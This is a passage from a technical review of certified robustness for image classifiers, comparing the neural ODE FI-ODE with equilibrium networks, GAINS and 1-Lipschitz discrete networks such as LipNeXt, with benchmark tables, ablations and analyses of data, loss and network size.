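### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues compare FI-ODE mainly with equilibrium networks. Instead of passing an image u through a sequence of layers, an equilibrium network computes a hidden state z that satisfies z = σ(Wz + Uu + b). Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020) explain in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks* that z is a resting point of dz/dt = −z + σ(Wz + Uu + b), so if this equation contracts, its solutions converge to z from any starting state.

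In a monotone equilibrium network, the logarithmic norm of W is at most 1 − m for some m > 0, which guarantees exactly one solution z. *Estimating Lipschitz constants of monotone deep equilibrium models*, by Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter, bounds the Lipschitz constant of such networks. The map from the image to z has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖U‖/m, which has the same form as the limiting bound Lᵤ/ρ for a contracting flow with a constant input. In the table, "monotone" means a network certified with this bound.

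| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Monotone | 95.60 | 94.42 | 83.09 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | FI-ODE | 99.35 | 99.09 | 95.75 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Monotone | 95.60 | 93.09 | 50.56 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | FI-ODE | 99.35 | 98.83 | 81.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | Monotone | 66.66 | 50.51 | below 7.37 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | FI-ODE | 78.34 | 67.45 | 42.27 |

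At radius 0.2 on MNIST, FI-ODE certified 82% of the images it classified correctly, while the monotone network certified 53%, so better clean accuracy does not fully explain FI-ODE's advantage. At radius 0.1, FI-ODE's certified accuracy of 95.75% is also higher than the clean accuracy of any published CH-NODE on MNIST.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141, FI-ODE has a certified accuracy of 42.27% and an accuracy of 67.45% under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy could lie anywhere in that gap of about 25 percentage points. The monotone networks were tested only with PGD, so their accuracies under attack are not directly comparable with FI-ODE's.

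One equilibrium network has a higher certified accuracy on MNIST than FI-ODE, but that accuracy was measured on far fewer images. In *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021) certified 99 of the first 100 test images at radius 0.1, and the network misclassified the other one. With only 100 images, the 95% confidence interval for the certified accuracy starts at about 94%, so it includes FI-ODE's 95.75%.

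The method describes ReLU exactly with polynomial equations and inequalities. For each rival class, it sets up the problem of finding the largest lead that class could gain within the permitted perturbations. It then relaxes this problem to a semidefinite program, which a solver can handle efficiently and which never underestimates that lead. For a network with 87 hidden neurons, this took about 1,350 seconds per image on a laptop, so the full test set would take about five months.

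Chen, Magron and colleagues also certified 91 of the 100 images with a single Lipschitz constant of 4.67, which took 1,500 seconds to compute and could be used for every image. They required the margin to exceed 2Lε, but √2 Lε is enough in ℓ2, so those 91 certificates hold up to a radius of 0.141. The simple product of norms gave a constant of 4.80 and certified the same number of images. For this network, the more elaborate Lipschitz bound was therefore hardly better in ℓ2, and only the image-by-image analysis made a clear difference.

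### What each part of FI-ODE contributes

Huang and colleagues train FI-ODE without solving the differential equation. For each training image, they draw 512 random states and penalise the network wherever the lead of the correct class does not grow fast enough. This method is called Lyapunov training, after the function V. The states come from the whole simplex for the first ten epochs, and the sampling then shifts gradually to the region of the correct class over the next fifty.

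They then removed one part at a time and measured the results on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141:

| Version | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FI-ODE | 78.34 | 67.45 | 42.27 |
| No sampling schedule | 73.15 | 64.87 | 41.43 |
| No Lyapunov training | 69.05 | 56.94 | 16.81 |
| No Lipschitz restriction | 82.83 | 74.81 | 0 |

The network without the Lipschitz restriction had the highest accuracy of the four, both on clean images and under attack, but its certified accuracy was zero. It may well be the most robust, but its Lipschitz constant is too large for the certificate to show this.

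Lyapunov training accounts for about 25 points of certified accuracy. It makes the flow point inward at the boundary, which the certificate checks, whereas an ordinary loss depends only on the final state. The sampling schedule raises clean accuracy by five points but certified accuracy by only 0.84. The smaller gain could also come from random variation between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs for this experiment. Without the schedule, the network certified 57% of the images it classified correctly, compared with 54% for the full version.

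### A certificate that includes the solver

*Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* presents GAINS, a method that certifies the numerical solver together with the network. This is difficult mainly because an ordinary adaptive solver can choose any step size in a continuous range, so a small region of images leads to infinitely many sequences of steps. GAINS restricts the solver to keeping its step size or multiplying or dividing it by a fixed whole number, such as 2. Many of the remaining sequences reach the same time with the same step size, and GAINS merges them at those points to form a graph. It then computes upper and lower bounds on the state through the graph.

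Changes in the solver's step size are a real problem. In a test on MNIST, an attack of ℓ∞ size 0.1 changed the sequence of steps for 98.9% of the images with an ordinarily trained network and 73.4% with one trained using GAINS.

GAINS can also train a network on the worst-case loss its bounds allow. The certified accuracies below are averages over three training runs, computed for ℓ∞ perturbations of the first 1,000 test images.

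| Dataset and ℓ∞ size | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 91.8 | 84.5 | 79.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 75.1 | 65.7 | 62.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.15 | 71.5 | 60.1 | 55.0 |

The GAINS guarantees are much stronger than they look next to FI-ODE's. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.2 cannot change any pixel by more than 0.2, so GAINS's certified accuracy of 79.7% on MNIST also holds at ℓ2 radius 0.2, where FI-ODE certified 81.65%. But the GAINS certificate also covers perturbations that change all 784 pixels by 0.2, which have an ℓ2 norm of 5.6. The trade-off is a lower clean accuracy, 91.8% compared with FI-ODE's 99.35%.

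Chen, Magron and colleagues certified 99% of their images for an equilibrium network at ℓ2 radius 0.1, but none at ℓ∞ radius 0.1. At that ℓ∞ radius, 85 of the 100 images were either already misclassified or became misclassified under a PGD attack.

GAINS's results depend on its training as much as on its bounds. An adversarially trained neural ODE kept 95.4% accuracy on MNIST under attacks of ℓ∞ size 0.1, more than the network trained with GAINS, but GAINS could not certify any images for it.

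### Equilibrium networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

Equilibrium networks have since overtaken FI-ODE on CIFAR-10. *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) reports a certified accuracy of 56.2% at a radius of 36/255, about 14 points above FI-ODE, but a clean accuracy of only 65.5%.

The construction of Revay and colleagues computes the weight matrix W from freely trainable matrices so that the whole map from image to scores has a chosen Lipschitz constant. Havens and colleagues used this construction with the constant set to 1, so the certified radius is the margin divided by √2.

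A built-in Lipschitz bound also helps on MNIST. Havens and colleagues trained a monotone network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and it certified 85.8% of the digits at radius 72/255 (about 0.282). After they converted it to the more general construction and trained it further, it certified 91.0%. FI-ODE certified 81.65% at the smaller radius of 0.2.

The CIFAR-10 result depends heavily on where training starts. Havens and colleagues first trained a discrete residual network with Lipschitz constant 1, whose layers generalise the convex potential layer. They then rewrote it as an equilibrium network that computes the same function. In the new network's W, each block of hidden units receives input only from earlier blocks, so solving for z means evaluating the original layers in order. They then trained this network for a further 40 epochs at a very low learning rate, which could add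 other connections.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium network, random start | 45.1 | 36.1 | 4.3 |
| Discrete network | 65.4 | 55.5 | 10.6 |
| Equilibrium network, started from the discrete one | 65.5 | 56.2 | 12.3 |

When randomly initialized, the equilibrium network certified fewer images than FI-ODE. The conversion and extra training contributed only 0.7 points of the 56.2%, and the discrete network had already achieved the rest.

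## Comparison with Lipschitz-constrained discrete networks

Some discrete networks certify far more CIFAR-10 images than any neural ODE has so far. Most of them use layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs. The layers' Lipschitz bounds multiply, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and its certified radius is the margin divided by √2. The same formula applies to a contracting neural ODE with L = 1, so certified accuracies at equal ℓ2 radii can be compared directly.

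### Layers that never stretch a distance

Dividing a linear layer's matrix W by its largest singular value makes the layer 1-Lipschitz, but also shrinks the other singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (−2, 1) and (2, −3) from the section on weights has singular values 4.13 and 0.97. After the division they are 1 and 0.23, so the layer preserves differences in one direction and shrinks those in another by more than three quarters. *LipSSD* (2026), which describes a 1-Lipschitz object detector, notes that small singular values also weaken gradients, and therefore keeps all singular values close to 1.

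An orthogonal layer preserves all distances because every singular value of its weight matrix W is 1. One way to keep W orthogonal during training is to train a skew-symmetric matrix A and compute W from it, either as the exponential e^A or by the Cayley transform, (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). Meunier and colleagues derive both from the rotation dx/dt = Ax. The exponential gives the exact solution after one unit of time, and a midpoint step of length 1 gives the Cayley transform of A/2. For rotation at unit speed in the plane, the exact solution turns the state by 57.3 degrees and the midpoint step turns it by 53.1 degrees. Both preserve its length, whereas an explicit Euler step of length 1 would multiply it by √2.

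Each construction has its limits. The Cayley transform cannot produce a matrix with eigenvalue −1, such as a reflection, as Luo and colleagues note in their review of Lipschitz continuity. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) cuts off the infinite series for the exponential, which can leave a layer that stretches distances slightly. Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) multiplies W by the inverse square root of WWᵀ, but the Newton iteration that computes it can fail for badly conditioned weights. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, describe these problems and propose a layer without iteration (BRO):

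W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

It reverses the part of the input that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged.

Cayley, LOT and BRO layers make a convolution orthogonal by applying a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, and then making those matrices orthogonal. They do this because making the filters orthogonal does not make the whole layer orthogonal.

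Rescaled layers are not exactly orthogonal in general. The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) divides column i of W by the square root of Σ_j |(WᵀW)_ij|. In the 2×2 example, this divides the columns by 4 and 4.24, and the singular values become 1 and 0.24. If the columns of W are perpendicular, the rescaled matrix is exactly orthogonal. The convex potential layer (CPL), an Euler step of a gradient flow, uses the norm of W to set its step size. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) has the same residual form but replaces the norm with a rescaling like AOL's.

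The activation function can also shrink distances, as ReLU does wherever its inputs are negative. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which groups the entries into pairs and puts the larger entry of each pair first, so (1, 3) and (3, 1) both become (3, 1). Near any pair with unequal entries, MaxMin either leaves both entries in place or swaps them, so it preserves distances between nearby inputs.

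LipNeXt, the network of Hu and colleagues, stores its orthogonal matrices directly and multiplies each one by a small rotation at every training step. For the smallest updates, it approximates the rotation by I + A + A²/2, which stretches lengths by less than one part in a million. These errors accumulate, so the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every epoch.

LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with shifts, moving some channels of the image by one pixel in each direction. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. (The theorem fails for filters as large as the image. In one dimension, the filter (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 preserves all distances on a ring of four pixels. But the theorem is true for 3 by 3 filters on images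 at least five pixels wide.)

### Certified accuracies on CIFAR-10

The first row is FI-ODE, the neural ODE that Huang and colleagues certified by checking its flow at the decision boundary. The other rows come from Hu and colleagues, who took many of the earlier results from Lai and colleagues. Within each group, these rows run roughly from 2021 to January 2026. "Generated" means that training also used images from a diffusion model.

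| Network | Parameters (millions) | Extra data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FI-ODE | – | None | 78.3 | 42.3 | – | – |
| Cayley Large | 21 | None | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC-20 | 27 | None | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| LOT-20 | 18 | None | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| CPL XL | 236 | None | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL Large | 136 | None | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
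| SLL X-Large | 236 | None | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83 | None | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 | None | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 | None | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | None | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| Cayley | 68 | Generated | 86.7 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 54.3 |
| BRO | 68 | Generated | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | Generated | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
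| LipNeXt | 512 | Generated | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

(LiResNet is an exception to the rule of 1-Lipschitz layers. It estimates the constant of each block and penalises the product during training.)

At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt certifies 81.7% of the test images, almost twice as many as FI-ODE. The best figure without generated data is 73.2%, 31 points above FI-ODE. The equilibrium network with a built-in Lipschitz bound certifies 56.2%, which is between FI-ODE and Cayley Large.

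Cayley Large is the most informative comparison for FI-ODE because both use the same kind of orthogonal layer. Both were trained only on the standard CIFAR-10 training set. FI-ODE is nearly 4 points more accurate on clean images, but it certifies only 54% of the images it classifies correctly, compared with 82% for Cayley Large. Clean accuracy, layer type and extra data therefore can't explain Cayley Large's 19-point lead in certified accuracy.

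The type of layer also matters little among the discrete networks. With generated data and between 59 and 83 million parameters, seven ways of controlling the Lipschitz constant all reach between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255. The Cayley layer went from 61.4% in the older network to 77.7% in the newer one, so most of that improvement must come from other changes, such as the architecture, training loss, size and data.

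### Network size

Without generated data, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 by 2 points, but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues found that enlarging the network further kept raising clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

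The convex potential networks also improved slightly with size. Meunier and colleagues raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 62.3% to 64.4%, averaged over three training runs, by increasing the convolutional layers from 20 to 120 and the linear layers from 7 to 15.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested whether 1-Lipschitz networks are too limited to fit the data. They trained networks for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, with the loss margin set to √2, enough to certify a radius of 1. One fully connected network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images at that radius, which is seven times the benchmark radius, so it had enough capacity to fit the training set. It did much worse on the test images. They expect larger networks to become useful once there is much more data.

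Results on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, support that expectation. On 400 of its classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers also helped, but not beyond 64, where certified accuracy was 26.9%, compared with 26.8% at 128 layers. On the full dataset, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters certified 41.2% of the images at radius 36/255, and a version trained for larger perturbations certified 22.4% at radius 1. Certifying an image at either radius takes one forward pass, whereas FI-ODE's grid of boundary states is already impractical for 100 classes.

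Model size alone is therefore unlikely to explain FI-ODE's deficit on CIFAR-10. However, nobody has isolated the effect of size on a certified neural ODE, because Huang and colleagues report only one size of image classifier.

### Training data

Training on generated images affects certified accuracy more than network size does. It raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt by 6 points at radius 36/255, 9.2 at 72/255 and 11.6 at 108/255. For BRO networks with 68 million parameters, the gains at the same radii were 7.7, 10.2 and 12 points.

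Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 to isolate the effect of dataset size. Each time they halved the number of images, they doubled the number of epochs to keep total computation constant. Each doubling of the dataset added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255. More computation without more data helped much less, and the benefit levelled off.

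In their 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues describe this growth as logarithmic and conclude that data augmentation cannot be scaled up indefinitely, since every further 5 points requires doubling the number of images. The growth must also slow as certified accuracy approaches 100%, and Prach and Lampert saw the curve flatten on MNIST. If FI-ODE improved at the same rate, it would need about 3.7 million images, 74 times the CIFAR-10 training set, to match the LipNeXt model that certifies 73.2% without generated data.

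Prach and Lampert also prove that robust classification can need far more data than ordinary classification. In their example, every input coordinate except the last is randomly 1 or −1. A fixed but arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of these coordinates, and the last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign encodes the label. An ordinary classifier can read the last coordinate and be right every time. But a small perturbation can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule, which requires seeing most of the combinations. With 23 coordinates there are about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover only about 1% of them. On average over all possible rules, no learning algorithm could then achieve a robust accuracy above 51%.

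CIFAR-10 shares some of this structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving only about 2% of the total variance. An ordinary network still classified 85% of the test images correctly. The 1,024 directions with the least variance contain 0.02% of the total, yet a network given only those directions reached 39%. These faint signals help an ordinary classifier, but a small perturbation can erase them.

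Nobody appears to have trained a certified neural ODE on generated images. The experiments on discrete networks suggest that doing so would help, but they give no reason to think it would help neural ODEs more than it helps discrete networks.

### Losses that reward margins

The choice of loss can matter more than the architecture. Prach and Lampert designed a single 1-Lipschitz architecture that reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one loss and 61.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 with another. The architecture therefore allows high clean accuracy, but nobody has found a loss that gives the same network both high clean accuracy and high certified accuracy.

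The loss used with AOL is cross-entropy with an offset subtracted from the correct class's score and all scores then divided by a temperature before the softmax. The offset means that the correct class's score must exceed the others by a larger margin. In an ordinary network, training could cancel the effect of the temperature by scaling up the scores, but the 1-Lipschitz constraint prevents this. A high temperature keeps rewarding larger margins on images already classified correctly. Brau and colleagues explain that this improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. AOL Large fits this pattern, with the lowest clean accuracy in the table (71.6%) but the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 among networks without extra data.

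The SOC-20 row is another example. It adds a different activation and a loss term that rewards margins to the original network. When Meunier and colleagues reproduced the original, its clean accuracy was 78.0%, and its certified accuracy was 62.7% at 36/255 and 30.3% at 108/255. The additions therefore barely changed certified accuracy at the smallest radius but raised it by 5.7 points at the largest. Because both changed together, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss term.

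Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot have large margins on every image. Their logit annealing loss therefore reduces the reward for images whose margins are already large, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

FI-ODE's Lyapunov training already uses a margin-seeking loss, so the absence of such a loss cannot explain its deficit, though a better one might reduce the deficit. The effect of a margin-seeking loss on certified accuracy is unknown for models trained only to contract, such as the CH-NODE.

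### Loose and unsound certificates

Multiplying the norms of unconstrained layers can make a certificate useless, as it did for the version of FI-ODE without a Lipschitz restriction. Orthogonal layers largely avoid this problem because each layer attains its bound in every direction.

The remaining looseness in FI-ODE comes mostly from how it checks the flow. For the same trained network, certified accuracy was almost 9 points lower with the Lipschitz check than with CROWN. The certificate is also stricter than classification requires. It checks every state on the decision boundary, although the trajectory starts at the centre and never returns to the boundary if the certificate holds.

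FI-ODE scored 67.5% under AutoAttack, so no valid certificate for the trained network could give a higher certified accuracy. A perfect certificate might exceed Cayley Large's 61.4%, but not the 73.2% that LipNeXt certifies without extra data. At least 5.7 points of the 31-point gap in certified accuracy between FI-ODE and LipNeXt must reflect a real difference in robustness.

Convex potential layers may also be more robust than their certificates suggest. Meunier and colleagues point out that these layers have only an upper bound on their Lipschitz constant, so the real constant may be smaller. Their smallest network and a 10-layer SOC network had similar certified accuracies at 36/255 (62.3% and 62.0%), but under a 10-step PGD attack of ℓ2 size 0.8, their network's accuracy was more than 10 points higher. PGD can miss perturbations that cause errors, so this is only indirect evidence of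 a loose certificate.

A certificate can also overstate robustness. Brau and colleagues describe a test in which a published certifier certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST images at radius 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than this figure allows. They also warn that because LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic, the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on rounding throughout the computation. If every layer's norm were 0.1% too high, 32 layers would stretch distances by up to about 3%, and the certified radii could be too large by the same proportion.

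### Why the best designs preserve distances

With the Lipschitz bound fixed at 1, any unnecessary shrinking reduces the margin without lowering the bound, so the certified radius falls too. If each of 32 layers shrinks the difference between two classes by 5%, only 19% of it is left at the end, and the certified radius falls to about a fifth.

A classifier that turns 3,072 pixel values into ten scores has to discard some information. Orthogonal networks can leave most of this discarding to the final layers. For instance, a wide matrix with WWᵀ = I preserves differences in some directions and removes them in the others. In earlier layers, activations such as MaxMin bring distant images together by folding the space like a sheet of paper, without shrinking the distances between neighbouring points.

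Strong contraction can reduce the certified radius. Uniform shrinking leaves the radius unchanged because it scales the margin and the Lipschitz bound L equally, but if class differences shrink faster than the certified rate, the margin falls without a matching reduction in L. In the CH-NODE example with damping γ = 50, the flow's certified factor is 0.98, yet a class difference along one of the steepest directions could almost vanish by T = 1.2.

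Experiments suggest that preserving distances helps, but they do not isolate its effect. Hu and colleagues report that AOL, CPL and SLL layers, which are free to shrink distances, become nearly orthogonal by the end of training. This suggests that shrinking does not help, but it also means that comparing these layers with orthogonal ones reveals little about the effect of preserving distances. With generated data, SLL reached 76.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, within the range of the orthogonal layers.

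One of LipNeXt's ablations comes closer to a controlled test. With an added signal encoding each pixel's position, filling the edges of shifted images with zeros, which does not preserve all distances, gave a certified accuracy of 72.6%, compared with 73.2% for wrapping them around. Without that signal, zeros did slightly better, 72.4% against 72.1%, probably because they mark where the edges are. Both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Nobody seems to have measured how certified accuracy changes with a neural ODE's contraction rate when its architecture, loss and data are held fixed.

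### What continuous depth offers

Discrete networks already benefit from the continuous view, which underlies the convex potential layer and explains Cayley and SOC layers. Residual layers like the convex potential layer are also expressive. Brau and colleagues cite a theorem by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. Whether this holds for several outputs, which a classifier with more than two classes needs, is still open.

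A neural ODE also does not need orthogonal matrices. The field −Aᵀσ(Ax + b) is non-expansive for every A, and a CH-NODE can contract with any K if its damping is high enough. Hu and colleagues consider orthogonality constraints the main obstacle to scaling up discrete networks, although LipNeXt reduces the extra work to at most five matrix multiplications per update. The advantage of a neural ODE also shrinks once a solver turns it into layers, because the norm of the weights then limits the step size. FI-ODE, which has the best certified result on CIFAR-10 among neural ODEs, still uses orthogonal layers.

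A neural ODE can share weights across depth by using the same f at every time. Running the equation for longer then adds no parameters, and a single bound on f applies to the whole run. This could help where memory is scarce, since the discrete networks in the table have between 18 and 512 million parameters. But a discrete network can also repeat a layer, and nobody appears to have compared the certified accuracies of the two kinds at equal parameter counts.

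The guarantees for neural ODEs can also hold for all times, since a contraction rate bounds the distance between trajectories no matter when integration stops. FI-ODE's certificate is stronger in one respect, because it proves that the state never leaves the region of the predicted class. This matters little for an image classifier, which outputs one label and stops, but a controller has to keep a machine safe for as long as it runs.

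Huang and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated segway, a vehicle that falls over without constant correction. They trained a small network to control it and certified that the state would stay within a safe region even if each physical parameter of the model was off by up to 2%. In tests with 1,000 starting states and parameters chosen to cause failure, the vehicle always stayed within the region. A standard robust linear controller, which had no certificate, kept it there in 92.8% of the tests. The certification took about 55 minutes on a desktop processor, compared with 3 seconds if the parameters were known exactly. The method covers the edge of the safe region with a grid, which was manageable because the segway's state has only three numbers. Huang and colleagues leave higher-dimensional systems to future work.
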